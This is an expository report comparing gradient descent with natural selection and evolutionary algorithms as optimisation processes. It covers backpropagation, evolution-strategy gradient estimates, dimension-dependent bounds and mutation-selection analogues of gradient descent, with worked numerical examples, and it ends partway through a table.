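# Gradient descent and evolution compared as optimisation processes

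## How gradient descent and evolution each work

Gradient descent and evolution both improve a design through many small changes. Gradient descent is the standard method for training neural networks, the programs behind speech recognisers, image classifiers and chatbots. It calculates how each adjustable number in the network affects the error, then shifts every number slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Evolution works on a population of variants. Variants that do better leave more copies, with small alterations, so the make-up of the population changes. In nature, this has produced eyes and wings, and since the 1970s computer scientists have built search programs that follow the same pattern.

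Gradient descent and evolution can both produce a working design that nobody drew up in detail, so people are tempted to draw conclusions about one from the other. Whether those conclusions hold depends on the mechanisms, which differ more than this similarity suggests.

### Designs, objectives and steps

We can treat every possible version of a design as a point in a space. For a network with two adjustable numbers, called parameters, the space is a plane. With a million parameters, it has a million directions. The number of parameters is the dimension of the space, d. For an organism, the points are genomes, strings of DNA letters that change in jumps rather than smoothly.

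An objective gives each point a value, which the search improves. The objective is called loss when lower is better, and fitness or reward when higher is better. An evaluation is one measurement of the objective for one candidate. An iteration is one update, which is a training step in gradient descent and a generation in evolution. Both kinds of search move locally, from one point to a nearby one. "Optimisation" here loosely means any process that reliably moves an objective in one direction, and some conclusions change under stricter definitions.

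### Gradient descent

Take a single parameter w and the loss (w − 3)², which is smallest at w = 3. At w = 5 the loss is 4 and its slope is 2(w − 3) = 4, so raising w by 0.001 would raise the loss by about 0.004. Gradient descent moves w against the slope, by an amount proportional to it:

w ← w − η × slope

The constant η is the step size, or learning rate. With η = 0.1, w goes from 5 to 4.6 and the loss falls from 4 to 2.56. The next step is shorter because the slope at 4.6 is only 3.2. With η = 1, the step from 5 instead lands on w = 1, where the loss is 4 again, and with any larger η the loss grows at every step.

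With many parameters, there is one slope for each, and the list of these slopes is the gradient, written ∇f for an objective f. The same rule applies to every parameter at once, moving each against its own slope. It does so because f falls most steeply in the direction of the negative gradient, as Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015) explain in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*. Where every slope is zero, the rule makes no further change, even if a lower point lies elsewhere. Methods that use the gradient are called first-order methods.

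Getting the slopes is the hard part. Backpropagation gets them all from one pass forward through the calculation and one pass back, whereas nudging each weight in turn and measuring the loss again takes a separate evaluation for every weight. Baydin and colleagues demonstrate backpropagation on a small function, ln x₁ + x₁x₂ − sin x₂, at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5. The forward pass computes the pieces in order and stores them: ln 2 = 0.693, 2 × 5 = 10, sin 5 = −0.959, and the total, 11.652. The backward pass starts from the total and works out how much it would change if each piece changed. x₂ affects the total by two routes. Its slope through the product is x₁, which is 2, and its slope through the sine term is −cos 5, which is −0.284, so its overall slope is 1.716. The same pass also gives the slope for x₁, 1/2 + 5 = 5.5.

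A large network has vastly more routes from weights to loss, but the backward pass visits each stored piece only once. According to Baydin and colleagues, computing a gradient usually takes two to three times as much computation as evaluating the function, and always less than six times as much, however many parameters there are. The drawback is memory use, which in the worst case grows in proportion to the number of operations. Several researchers found the method independently. Many cite Linnainmaa's 1970 work as the first published description, and Rumelhart and colleagues made the method famous in 1986.

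A second economy concerns the data. The loss of a network is usually an average over n training examples, so the full gradient requires a pass over all of them. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which goes back to Robbins and Monro, takes one random example i and steps against the gradient of that example's loss fᵢ alone:

full gradient: w ← w − (η/n) × (∇f₁(w) + … + ∇fₙ(w))

SGD: w ← w − η × ∇fᵢ(w)

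A single SGD step may raise the average loss, but the steps point downhill on average. The case for sampling rests largely on redundancy in the data. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2016) illustrates this with a training set made of ten copies of a smaller one. The full-gradient method does ten times the work on the larger set for the same step, while SGD does the same work as on the smaller set. Real data seldom repeat exactly, but they overlap a good deal.

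The drawback of SGD appears late in training. Far from the minimum, the gradients of nearly all the examples point in similar directions. Near the minimum they disagree, so the parameters jitter unless the step size shrinks. For bowl-shaped losses, Bottou and colleagues report that getting within ε of the minimum takes work proportional to n log(1/ε) with the full-gradient method, where n is the number of training examples, and 1/ε with SGD. SGD therefore needs more work when ε is very small, but its work does not grow with n, which can be in the hundreds of millions.

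Common practice lies between the extremes, with each step using the average gradient over a mini-batch, a small random subsample of the data. According to *Speeding-Up Convergence via Sequential Subspace Optimization* (2014), on large, redundant data sets simple stochastic descent routinely beats full-data methods that also use curvature, by orders of magnitude.

### Natural selection

Natural selection changes a population through differences in survival and reproduction, without computing a slope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* retells Darwin's example of wolves. Wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often. Their pups inherit the long legs and breed in turn, so long legs spread through the population over generations.

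The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced the argument for evolution by natural selection to three conditions: individuals vary; the variation is partly heritable, so offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals; and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. Mutations, which are random changes in DNA, supply new variation, and sexual reproduction recombines the DNA of two parents.

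These conditions are a good guide but a poor definition, because evolution by natural selection can occur without all of them. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) imagines two types of organism that both reproduce by splitting in two, one type faster than the other. Every individual leaves exactly two offspring, so the third condition fails, but the faster type still takes over. Godfrey-Smith also doesn't require variation to be random. Selection can act on variation that is already biased in a useful direction, although selection may then explain less of the result.

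Population geneticists write one generation of selection as arithmetic. Suppose a gene comes in two versions, A and a, with frequencies p and q = 1 − p, and each organism carries two copies. Let w_D, w_H and w_R be the fitness of organisms with AA, Aa and aa. The frequency of A in the next generation is then

p′ = (w_D p² + w_H pq) / (w_D p² + 2 w_H pq + w_R q²)

With p = 0.5 and fitnesses of 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9, p′ is 0.525, so A gains 2.5 percentage points, and its share moves towards 100% over further generations. If the mixed type instead has a fitness of 1.0 and both others 0.9, p′ stays at 0.5 even though selection acts in every generation. Darwin knew of such standstills. Some plants keep two or three forms of flower indefinitely, which he explained by the benefit of crossing between forms. Even the loose sense of optimisation therefore fits these plants less well than it fits the wolves.

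### Evolutionary algorithms

An evolutionary algorithm is a computer search modelled on evolution. The programmer chooses an encoding for the candidates, a fitness function, and rules for variation and selection. In *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things*, Eiben and Smith define mutation as a random change to one parent's encoding, such as flipping bits or adding a small random number to each value. They define recombination, or crossover, as building a child from pieces of two or more parents, and selection as using fitness scores to decide which candidates become parents and which survive.

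Genetic algorithms keep a population of candidates and apply selection, recombination and mutation to it. Eiben and Smith describe an example in which the candidates are formulas for fitting a data set, and a formula with a smaller error has a higher fitness. Specialists call this genetic programming, a close relative of genetic algorithms that uses the same loop. The program holds 100 formulas and picks 50 as parents, with probability proportional to fitness. It pairs the parents at random, swaps pieces within each pair to make two children, and mutates the children. The 50 parents and 50 children form the next generation.

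The same loop trains a neural network if lists of weights replace the formulas. It can also change the network's wiring. NEAT, a method Ken Stanley developed in 2002, tags every connection with a historical marker, and crossover uses the markers to line up the matching parts of two differently wired networks (Miikkulainen, 2024, *Fundamentals of Neuroevolution*).

Evolution strategies (ES), in the form that matters most for the comparison with gradient descent, have no lasting population. They keep one parameter vector. In the account given by OpenAI's *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017), an iteration starts with, say, 100 copies of the vector, each with a different dose of random noise. The program scores every copy, then moves the vector towards the copies that scored well, with more weight on higher scores. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025),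 in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, give the update in a form equivalent to this:

μ ← μ + α × (1/(Nσ)) × Σ vᵢ f(μ + σvᵢ)

Here μ is the current vector, α the step size, N the population size, σ the size of the noise, vᵢ the i-th random noise vector and f the fitness. The update uses values of f but not its slopes, which makes ES a zeroth-order method. The weighted average still estimates the gradient of a blurred objective, which is the average fitness over the cloud of noisy copies. This blurred objective has a slope even where f jumps.

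Gradient-based and evolutionary methods can both train a small network. Miikkulainen lists test accuracies for a two-layer network that classifies handwritten digits. It reached 98.9% with Adam, a popular variant of SGD; 98.1% with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that also adapts the shape of its noise; 96.2% with OpenAI's version of ES; and 82.4% with a simple genetic algorithm. The list omits how many evaluations each method used, so it doesn't show how much computation each required.

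### A two-parameter example

Let the loss be L(x, y) = x² + 4y², with its minimum at (0, 0), and start at (2, 1), where L = 4 + 4 = 8.

The gradient is (2x, 8y), which is (4, 8) at the start, so the loss there is twice as sensitive to y as to x. With a step size of 0.05, the move is (−0.2, −0.4), which leads to (1.8, 0.6), where the loss is 3.24 + 1.44 = 4.68.

We can instead try four random mutations, without using the formula for the gradient. To keep the comparison fair, each has the same length as the gradient step, about 0.45.

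| Mutation | New point | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| (+0.2, −0.4) | (2.2, 0.6) | 6.28 |
| (−0.4, +0.2) | (1.6, 1.2) | 8.32 |
| (+0.4, +0.2) | (2.4, 1.2) | 11.52 |
| (−0.4, −0.2) | (1.6, 0.8) | 5.12 |

Two of the four are improvements. Plain selection keeps the best, at 5.12, a little worse than the gradient step.

A genetic algorithm might keep the two best candidates and cross them. A child with x = 1.6 from one parent and y = 0.6 from the other has a loss of 4.00, lower than the gradient step achieved, while the opposite cross, (2.2, 0.8), has a loss of 7.40. The first child is also further from the start than the gradient step, at a distance of about 0.57. It also helps that the loss splits into one part for x and another for y, so a good x and a good y stay good when combined. When parameters interact, the child of two good parents can be worse than either.

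An evolution strategy uses all four results, including the bad ones. It scores each mutation by how far its loss fell below the mean of 7.81, giving +1.53, −0.51, −3.71 and +2.69. It then multiplies each mutation by its score and averages the results to get a direction of roughly (−0.51, −0.50). The worst candidate contributes the most to this estimate, because its large negative score moves the estimate away from that mutation. The steepest downhill direction is (−1, −2), so the estimate is about 19 degrees off. A step of length 0.45 in the estimated direction gives a loss of 4.71, almost as good as the gradient step.

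Four mutations can sample the directions in a plane fairly well, but they would give very little information about a space with a million dimensions. Without a gradient, evolution would have to test many more mutations there to find a good direction.

### Why a claim about one may fail for another

This report compares gradient training with two processes called "evolution", natural selection in living populations and evolutionary algorithms on computers. These two are easier to confuse with each other than with gradient training.

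Eiben and Smith list the main differences between natural evolution and evolutionary algorithms. In nature, observers infer fitness afterwards from which organisms survived and bred. In an algorithm, fitness is a number that someone defined in advance and that drives selection. The algorithm therefore favours candidates with high fitness scores by construction, whereas the same claim about wolves requires an argument about what the fitness function is. Natural selection pressures come partly from predators and rivals that are also evolving. Natural populations grow, shrink and die out, while algorithms usually keep the population size constant. In nature, a genome develops into a body through a long process influenced by the environment, whereas most algorithms use a simple formula to turn the encoding into a candidate. ASU News' *Cyber-evolution* (2021) describes another departure from nature,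 which is that evolutionary computation tends to apply strong selection to small populations. Findings from such runs may not carry over to large populations under weak selection.

Evolutionary algorithms can also depart from biology. For example, a child can have ten parents. An algorithm can also improve a candidate by local search during its "lifetime" and write the improvement directly back into the candidate's encoding.

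Researchers disagree somewhat about whether evolutionary algorithms count as evolution. Eiben and Smith hold that they do, and cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that variation, heredity and selection are enough. OpenAI wrote that evolution strategies (ES) have "very little to do with biological evolution". Both positions are reasonable, because they concern different algorithms. In a genetic algorithm, individual candidates survive and leave offspring that resemble them, much as Lewontin's conditions require. In ES, no candidate survives the iteration, and the algorithm keeps only a single vector, which shifts from one iteration to the next.

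Gradient training resembles natural selection even less. It usually adjusts a single network, which has no offspring or rivals, and it uses information about how the loss depends on each weight, so it needs a loss with usable slopes. A network of on/off switches doesn't provide them, so evolutionary algorithms can train such a network but plain gradient descent can't. The lasting mixture of flower forms also has no direct counterpart in a single weight vector. The proof that an evolution strategies (ES) update estimates a gradient applies to the weighted average used in that update. Natural selection doesn't deliberately compute such an average, and any similar result for it has to start from assumptions about mutation, inheritance and population size.

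## First-order and zeroth-order search: what a gradient tells that a score does not

Evaluating a network at one setting of its d weights produces a single number, the score, whereas backpropagation computes d slopes, one per weight, with about as much computation as a few evaluations. Evolution strategies (ES) estimate the same slopes from scores alone. Their updates point in the right direction on average, but when d is large, any single update is mostly noise.

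### Why a gradient costs so little

Multiplying 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 from left to right gives running products of 6, 24 and 120. Working backwards then gives the slope for each factor, which is how sensitive the result is to that factor. The last step was 24 × 5, so the slope for the factor 5 is 24 and the slope for the 24 is 5. The 24 came from 6 × 4, so the slope for the factor 4 is 6 × 5 = 30 and the slope for the 6 is 4 × 5 = 20. The 6 came from 2 × 3, so the slope for the factor 2 is 3 × 20 = 60 and the slope for the factor 3 is 2 × 20 = 40. Working backwards took four multiplications, compared with three for the forward calculation.

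We could also get each slope separately by multiplying the other three factors. That takes eight multiplications in total, which is hardly worse. But with 1,000 factors, the separate calculations take 998,000 multiplications, compared with 1,996 for the backward sweep.

In their survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026) use this kind of product to introduce a general theorem. Any program that computes f is a sequence of elementary operations, each with a small number of inputs. The backward sweep visits every link between an operation and one of its inputs once, doing a fixed amount of work each time. The number of links is at most a constant times the number of operations. Computing the whole gradient therefore takes at most C times as much work as evaluating f once, where C depends on which elementary operations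 the program may use but not on d.

This is the cheap gradient principle, which *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) traces to an observation by Phil Wolfe. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) states it formally as the Baur–Strassen theorem. Published values of C vary with the program and what one counts. In a benchmark in *DiffSharp* (2015), the ratio of running times approached 2 as the number of variables grew, while *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives 4 to 5 as common.

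The saving depends on how many inputs and outputs the program has. Baydin and colleagues compare differentiating forwards and backwards through a program. The computation required grows with the number of inputs in the forward direction and with the number of outputs in the backward direction. Training a network is the ideal case for the backward direction because it has billions of inputs (the weights) and one output (the loss).

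Finite differences estimate the gradient by nudging one weight at a time, which takes d + 1 evaluations for d weights and gives only approximate slopes. If one evaluation of a network with 7 billion weights took a second, this would take about 222 years, while backpropagation would take a few seconds.

Second derivatives are less efficient to compute than gradients. According to Gasnikov and colleagues, computing all d² second derivatives by standard methods takes on the order of d times as much work as evaluating the function once. Programmers often limit the memory needed for the backward sweep by using checkpointing, which stores only some values from the forward pass and recomputes the rest.

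### Deriving the ES estimator

At the current vector μ, the blurred objective of the previous section is

f_σ(μ) = E[f(μ + σv)]

Each of the d components of the noise vector v is an independent draw from the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and E denotes the average over v.

To find the slope of f_σ, hold every point in the space fixed and move μ slightly. The value of f at each point stays the same, but the weight of each point in the average changes. Points on the side towards which μ moves become more likely, and points on the other side less likely. For the bell curve, the weight of the point μ + σv changes at a relative rate of v/σ. Therefore

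∇f_σ(μ) = (1/σ) × E[v × f(μ + σv)]

The result contains no slopes of f, because the derivation differentiates only the bell curve. Replacing the average over all draws with an average over N draws gives the ES update.

Unmodified, the formula gives very noisy estimates. For the loss (w − 3)² at w = 5, the slope is 4. With σ = 0.1, a draw of v = 1 gives a score of 4.41 and an estimate of 4.41/0.1 = 44.1, while a draw of v = −1 gives a score of 3.61 and an estimate of −36.1. The two estimates average to 4, but each is far from the true slope. Most of the error comes from the part of the score that both points share, which the division by σ magnifies.

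Since v averages to zero, we can subtract any constant from the scores without changing the average estimate. Subtracting the score at the centre, which is 4, turns the two estimates into 4.1 and 3.9. Paired perturbations go one step further. They evaluate f on both sides of μ and use the difference:

(1/(2σ)) × v × [f(μ + σv) − f(μ − σv)]

In the example, this gives exactly 4 for v = 1, because the curvature of the loss raises both scores equally and cancels. The estimate still varies with the draw, since it equals 4v², which is 1 for v = 0.5 and 16 for v = 2. Its average over draws is 4.

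Gasnikov and colleagues stress that this estimator differs in kind from finite differences, which approximate the gradient of f with some error. The average of the ES estimator is exactly the gradient of f_σ. If f is convex and its gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, f_σ lies above f by no more than σ²Ld/2. This bound grows with the dimension d, so high-dimensional problems require a smaller σ to keep f_σ equally close to f (a later section covers the small-mutation limit).

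The randomness that remains after pairing is a bigger problem when the number of dimensions, d, is large. For small σ, one pair gives the estimate (g·v)v, where g is the true gradient and g·v is the slope along v. The estimate averages to g, but its squared length averages (d + 2) times that of g, so when d is large, nearly all of a single estimate is perpendicular to the gradient.

### The forward and sideways parts of an update

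In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) split an ES update into a part along the true gradient and a part at right angles to it. They normalise each score by subtracting the population's mean score and dividing by the standard deviation. The update is α times the average of the noise vectors, each weighted by its normalised score.

Suppose the reward is a tilted plane near μ. Each noise vector vᵢ has a forward component uᵢ along the gradient and a sideways component spread over the other d − 1 directions. On a plane the sideways component does not affect the reward, so the normalised score of candidate i is uᵢ.

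The forward part of the update is α times the average of uᵢ², which is α on average. A candidate that happened to move forwards gets a positive weight, and one that moved backwards gets a negative weight, so both contribute forward movement. In any one sideways direction, the weights have nothing to do with the noise. The contributions of the N candidates have random signs and largely cancel, leaving a typical size of α/√N. There are d − 1 such directions, and by Pythagoras their combined length is

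sideways part ≈ α × √((d − 1)/N)

For the two-parameter example in the previous section, which used four mutations, the formula gives a sideways part half as long as the forward part, which puts the update about 27 degrees from the gradient. The estimate in that example was 19 degrees off. For d = 7 billion and N = 30, the sideways part is √(7,000,000,000/30), or about 15,000, times as long as the forward part, and the update is about 89.996 degrees from the gradient. Making the two parts equal would take about 7 billion candidates, as many evaluations as finite differences require.

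On a tilted plane this doesn't matter, because sideways movement costs nothing. On a curved hill it does. Let Q be the table of curvatures, counted as positive where the reward bends downwards, and let tr(Q) be their sum over d perpendicular directions. Keeping only the two main terms, Dailey and colleagues find an average gain per iteration of

gain ≈ αρ‖g‖ − α² tr(Q)/(2N)

where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient and ρ is the correlation between the scores and the forward components. The forward part earns the first term, and the sideways wandering costs the second. The iteration improves the reward on average only if α is below 2Nρ‖g‖/tr(Q), and the best α is half of that.

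The limit is severe if the hill curves equally in every direction. Call that curvature λ, so that tr(Q) = dλ, and let the scores be exact and σ small, so that ρ is close to 1. Gradient ascent with a step of length ‖g‖/λ reaches the top in one step. The best forward step for ES is N/d times as long, or one part in 233 million for 7 billion parameters and 30 candidates. Each iteration gains that same fraction of the remaining height, so cutting the height to about 37% takes d/N iterations, or d evaluations. A larger population reduces the number of iterations but not the number of evaluations, as long as N stays well below d.

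The step size α also has to shrink during the run. As the search nears the top, ‖g‖ falls and the gain from forward movement falls with it. The loss from sideways movement depends on α, so if α is constant, this loss stays the same and progress stops before the top.

Errors in the scores reduce ρ. If each score carries a random error of size s, then according to Dailey and colleagues

ρ = ‖g‖ / √(‖g‖² + σ² tr(Q²)/2 + s²/σ²)

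A wider cloud makes the real differences between candidates larger relative to s, the error in the scores, but it also makes curvature a bigger source of differences unrelated to the gradient. The best σ makes the disturbances from score error and curvature equal. It grows only with the square root of s, so quadrupling the error doubles the best σ. With α set to its best value, the gain is proportional to Nρ², so halving ρ requires four times the population to compensate. Changing σ affects only how well the update points along the gradient, because the normalisation makes the update's length depend almost entirely on α, d and N.

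### Worst-case bounds

The factor of d in the example also appears in theorems about much wider classes of convex functions. These theorems bound the number of evaluations that the hardest function in a class requires. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, so it has no separate valleys.

Gasnikov and colleagues restate a result that Nesterov and Spokoiny published in 2017, after a 2011 preprint. The result holds when f is convex, its gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, the search starts within a distance R of the minimum, and every evaluation is exact. A method that uses two values per iteration, with Gaussian noise as in ES, then needs on the order of dLR²/ε evaluations to get within ε of the minimum value on average, compared with LR²/ε gradients for gradient descent. Both methods have accelerated versions,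 which reuse information from earlier steps, and these also differ by a factor of d.

For this class, even a cleverer method mostly cannot avoid the factor. Gasnikov and colleagues cite a lower bound that covers every method limited to exact function values, including randomised ones, and it matches the accelerated method over a wide range of accuracies. At very high accuracy, other tactics become possible, such as reconstructing a quadratic function completely from about d² values.

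Exact values are unusual in machine learning, where each evaluation typically uses a random sample of the data. *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013) analyses that case, assuming that the loss on each sample is convex, the search region has radius R, and the average squared length of the sampled gradients is at most G². With one sampled gradient per iteration, the error after k iterations is on the order of RG/√k. With two values per iteration, both measured on the same sample, it is on the order of RG√d/√k, where d is the number of parameters. Using values instead of gradients therefore multiplies the error by √d, and the number of iterations needed to reach a given error by d.

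| Information per iteration | Iterations to reach error ε, up to constants |
|---|---|
| Exact gradient, smooth convex f | LR²/ε |
| Two exact values, smooth convex f | dLR²/ε |
| Gradient on a random sample | R²G²/ε² |
| Two values on the same random sample | dR²G²/ε² |
| One value on a random sample | at least d²/ε² in the worst case (with R, G and the noise variance set to 1) |

The last row shows how much pairing can matter. A second value on the same sample cancels much of the noise that the sample introduced, which single values on different samples cannot do. Duchi and colleagues note that the gap between one value and two largely closes when the loss is linear. They also extend their result to m evaluations per iteration, where the penalty in the error becomes √(d/m) and disappears when m reaches d. The total number of evaluations is the same for any m up to d, about d/ε² when R and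 G are 1.

Their lower bound uses a simple family of problems in which the objective is a tilted plane in d dimensions. A hidden sign for each coordinate determines which direction is downhill along it, and random noise disturbs every slope. Finding a good solution requires getting most of the signs right. A sampled gradient gives a noisy reading of all d slopes at once, while a pair of scores gives only two combinations of those noisy slopes.

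A remark by Duchi and colleagues connects this to the cheap gradient principle. Suppose that computing a function value takes one unit of work, and so does computing each component of the gradient. The two methods then take the same total work, because the gradient method computes d components per iteration and the score method needs d times as many iterations. The gradient method has the advantage because backpropagation computes all d components in a few units of work.

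### Why the bounds may not describe a particular network

A network's loss may be much easier to minimise than the hardest function in a class. It also usually isn't convex, so the guarantees don't apply to it directly.

The hidden-sign problem is hard because all d coordinates matter equally. Suppose instead that the reward depends on only 100 of the 7 billion parameters and has the same curvature λ along each of them. Then tr(Q) is 100λ instead of 7 billion times λ. The best ES step with 30 candidates is about a quarter as long as the best gradient step, including the small effect of curvature along the gradient. The sideways part is still about 15,000 times the forward part, but almost all of it falls in directions that don't affect the reward. The ratio therefore measures how far the parameters move sideways relative to forward, but doesn't by itself measure how much the sideways movement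 reduces the reward.

This example depends on the effective dimension, the number of directions in which the objective changes appreciably. Gasnikov and colleagues hypothesise that a low effective dimension may explain why zeroth-order fine-tuning of language models works when d is around a billion. The equally curved hill can't be a good model of those networks. On such a hill, 500 iterations with 30 candidates would cover about 0.0002% of the height, but Dailey and colleagues got clear improvements from runs of that length.

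The penalty also depends on where the solution lies. The bounds above assume that the minimum is within a given straight-line distance of the start. If the limit is instead on the sum of the absolute changes to all parameters, which favours solutions that change a few parameters a lot, the factor for smooth convex functions falls from d to about √d. Gasnikov and colleagues warn that "exactly a factor of n" (their n is d here) has no meaning until such details are fixed.

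### When the gradient loses its advantage

Some objectives have no useful slope. Suppose the reward is 1 when a parameter is above zero and 0 otherwise. The slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so gradient ascent from −1 never moves. ES with σ = 1 can move from there, because about 16% of its candidates land above zero and the blurred reward has a slope of 0.24. But blurring helps only within a few multiples of σ of the jump. From −5, fewer than one candidate in three million lands above zero, so in practice the landscape is flat for ES too.

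Sharp corners are much less of a problem than jumps. Many networks use functions such as max(0, x), which has no single slope at x = 0. Backpropagation can return a wrong slope at such points. For example, |t| − |t| is zero for every t, so its slope is always zero, but a rule that chooses a slope for each copy of |t| separately can return 2 at t = 0. Gasnikov and colleagues cite work by Bolte and Pauwels showing that the output of automatic differentiation on such programs is still consistent enough to prove that stochastic gradient descent converges.

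Even where a gradient exists, it can be a poor guide to the overall shape of the loss. Consider the loss x² + 0.01 sin(1000x). The ripple never changes the loss by more than 0.01, but it changes the slope by up to 10. Near x = 1, the bowl x² has a slope of about 2, while the true slope ranges from about −8 to 12. A paired estimate with σ = 0.01 and v = 1 differs from the bowl's slope by at most 1. Averaging true gradients over the same cloud would also recover the bowl's slope, but each gradient could be off by up to 10. Long chains of calculation can produce similar effects, since small changes early in the chain may grow or die out. Sarkar and colleagues list these exploding and vanishing gradients, in networks that process long sequences, among the difficulties that ES can reduce.

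In many dimensions, ES still has to estimate the gradient from random directions, and the error in that estimate grows with the dimension. Blurring is therefore worthwhile only if the ripples distort the gradient more than this error does. Ordinary sampling noise isn't enough to reverse the comparison, since Duchi and colleagues already assume noisy gradients and still find the factor of d.

Finally, the objective may be a physical measurement, the output of someone else's simulation software, or a person's verdict on an answer. Backpropagation can't run through such an objective because it has no record of the operations that produced the score. If a network produces the behaviour being scored, gradient methods can still train it. They randomise the network's outputs instead of its weights, backpropagate through the probability of each output, and multiply the resulting gradient by the score.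 If no part of the system is differentiable, only zeroth-order methods are available.

In such cases the score is usually inexact, and a more accurate one takes longer to compute. When the error comes from independent random variation, halving it takes four times as many measurements. Gasnikov and colleagues therefore count total time instead of evaluations, which means choosing between many rough scores and fewer precise ones.

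## When mutation and selection amount to gradient descent

Evolution strategies (ES) estimate a gradient by averaging the scores of many candidates. A cruder procedure also follows the gradient on average. It changes every weight of a network slightly at random, then keeps or discards the whole change depending on how the loss changes. Population genetics has similar results for the average traits of a population and for the frequencies of its types. Each result depends on its own assumptions, and most of the results describe the average move, while individual moves can vary widely around it.

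### Keeping or discarding one mutation at a time

*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2021) analyses a search that holds one network at a time. Each iteration adds an independent normal random number, with mean 0 and variance σ², to each of the d weights. If the loss does not rise, the search keeps the mutated network. If the loss rises by ΔL, the search keeps the mutated network with probability e^(−βΔL) and otherwise returns to the old one. This is the Metropolis rule, which physicists use to simulate particles. The constant β sets how strict the search is, from accepting every mutation at β = 0 to accepting none that raise the loss at β = ∞.

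Suppose the loss is (w − 3)² and w = 5, where the slope is 4. Let β be 1, and let mutations of +0.01 and −0.01 be equally likely. The search always keeps the downhill mutation. The uphill one raises the loss by 0.0401, so the search keeps it with probability 0.961. The average move is (−0.01 + 0.961 × 0.01)/2, or about −0.0002, which matches a gradient descent step with a learning rate of 0.00005.

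The general derivation pairs each mutation ε with its mirror image −ε:

1. For tiny mutations, the loss changes by ε·g, where g is the gradient. One of the pair lowers the loss and the other raises it by the same amount, |ε·g|.
2. The search always accepts the downhill mutation, and accepts the uphill one with probability of about 1 − β|ε·g|.
3. The two moves nearly cancel, leaving an average of −(β/2)(ε·g)ε for the pair.
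4. Because the random numbers for different weights are independent, (ε·g)ε averages σ²g over all mutations.

The result is

average move = −(βσ²/2) × g

so the effective learning rate is βσ²/2. Each weight also jitters around this average with a variance of about σ² per iteration, since the search accepts almost every mutation. In the example, the jitter is 50 times the size of the average move.

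The second step requires β|ε·g| to be small, so β = ∞ needs a separate calculation. There the search accepts only the half of the mutations that go downhill. Their sideways parts cancel on average, and their downhill parts leave

average move = −(σ/√(2π)) × g/‖g‖

The average step is about 0.4σ long, however steep the slope. Whitelam and colleagues call this a form of clipped gradient descent. Both derivations hold for any network architecture, provided that the loss is a smooth, deterministic function of the weights and σ is small.

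Shrinking σ reduces the noise only when β = ∞. At finite β, halving σ quarters the learning rate, so the same progress takes four times as many iterations. Four times as many jitters of half the size spread just as far, so a single run stays noisy however small the mutations are. At β = ∞, halving σ only doubles the number of iterations, so the spread falls and each run comes closer to the path of gradient descent.

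The long-run behaviour differs too. Plain gradient descent stops wherever the slopes are zero, but a run at finite β never settles. Given enough time, it visits each network with probability proportional to e^(−βL), including networks on the far side of a hill in the loss.

### The numerical checks

Whitelam and colleagues first trained a network with 90 weights to reproduce one cycle of a sine wave, using β = ∞. They also ran gradient descent with steps of a fixed length, 0.00001, and chose σ so that one mutation moved the network a tenth as far on average. Individual mutation runs fluctuated around the path of gradient descent. After a million steps of gradient descent and ten million attempted mutations per run, the average of 1,000 mutation runs approximated that path, with some discrepancy in the largest weights.

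The match also held for a deep network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights, where the average of 100 runs was nearly the same network as gradient descent produced. At β = 1,000, individual runs on a single-layer network with 256 hidden nodes looked little like gradient descent. The average of 1,000 runs followed it, though less exactly than in the stricter search. Some mismatch is expected when runs spread out, because their average then moves with the average slope across many different networks, which need not equal the slope at the average network.

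These experiments confirm the predicted direction, but they don't compare how fast the two methods can learn. Gradient descent could have taken much larger steps, since its results did not change when Whitelam and colleagues made the learning rate ten times larger. With larger mutations, the evolutionary search could still learn but no longer followed gradient descent, and with very large mutations learning would take impractically long.

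### Keeping the best of many mutations

In *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic analyse a search that tries N random changes within a small distance and keeps the best one. They prove that if all N candidates are evaluated on the same mini-batch, the best change converges to the stochastic gradient descent (SGD) step for that mini-batch as N goes to infinity. The proof assumes a smooth loss, a nonzero gradient and a vanishing step size. Over a tiny distance the loss is almost linear, so the best reachable point lies in the direction of steepest descent, and with enough tries some candidate will land close to it. In this limit the noise also matches that of SGD, because it comes from the choice of mini-batch.

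However, the number of tries needed is enormous. By the formula that Kucharavy and colleagues use, a random direction in 100 dimensions lies within 60 degrees of the gradient about once in 20 million tries. On a tilted plane in the same space, an ES update with 100 candidates is typically about 45 degrees from the gradient, because it combines the scores of all the candidates. Kucharavy and colleagues exclude ES and genetic algorithms with crossover from their theorem because both build the next point from several candidates.

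### ES in very large networks

On average, an ES update follows the gradient of the blurred objective, which can differ from the gradient of f at the centre of the cloud, μ. Sarkar and colleagues work out when this difference vanishes as the dimension d grows. A Gaussian noise vector in d dimensions has a length close to √d, so nearly all candidates lie about σ√d from μ. If σ shrinks faster than 1/√d, this distance goes to zero, and the average update converges to the gradient of f at μ.

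The theorem assumes that the gradient of f varies smoothly within some fixed distance of μ, that f and its gradient grow no faster than a polynomial, and that the lengths of μ and of the gradient at μ do not grow with d. f can have jumps farther from μ because the cloud rarely reaches them.

A made-up example shows the threshold. Let the fitness be

f(x) = x₁ + ½ x₂ (x₃² + x₄² + … + x_d²)

with a million squared terms, and put μ at the origin. The true gradient is 1 along x₁ and 0 in every other direction. Blurring replaces each square by its average, σ², which creates a slope of 500,000σ² along x₂.

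| σ | σ√d | Blurred slope along x₁ | Blurred slope along x₂ | Angle to the true gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.3° |
| 0.001 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 27° |
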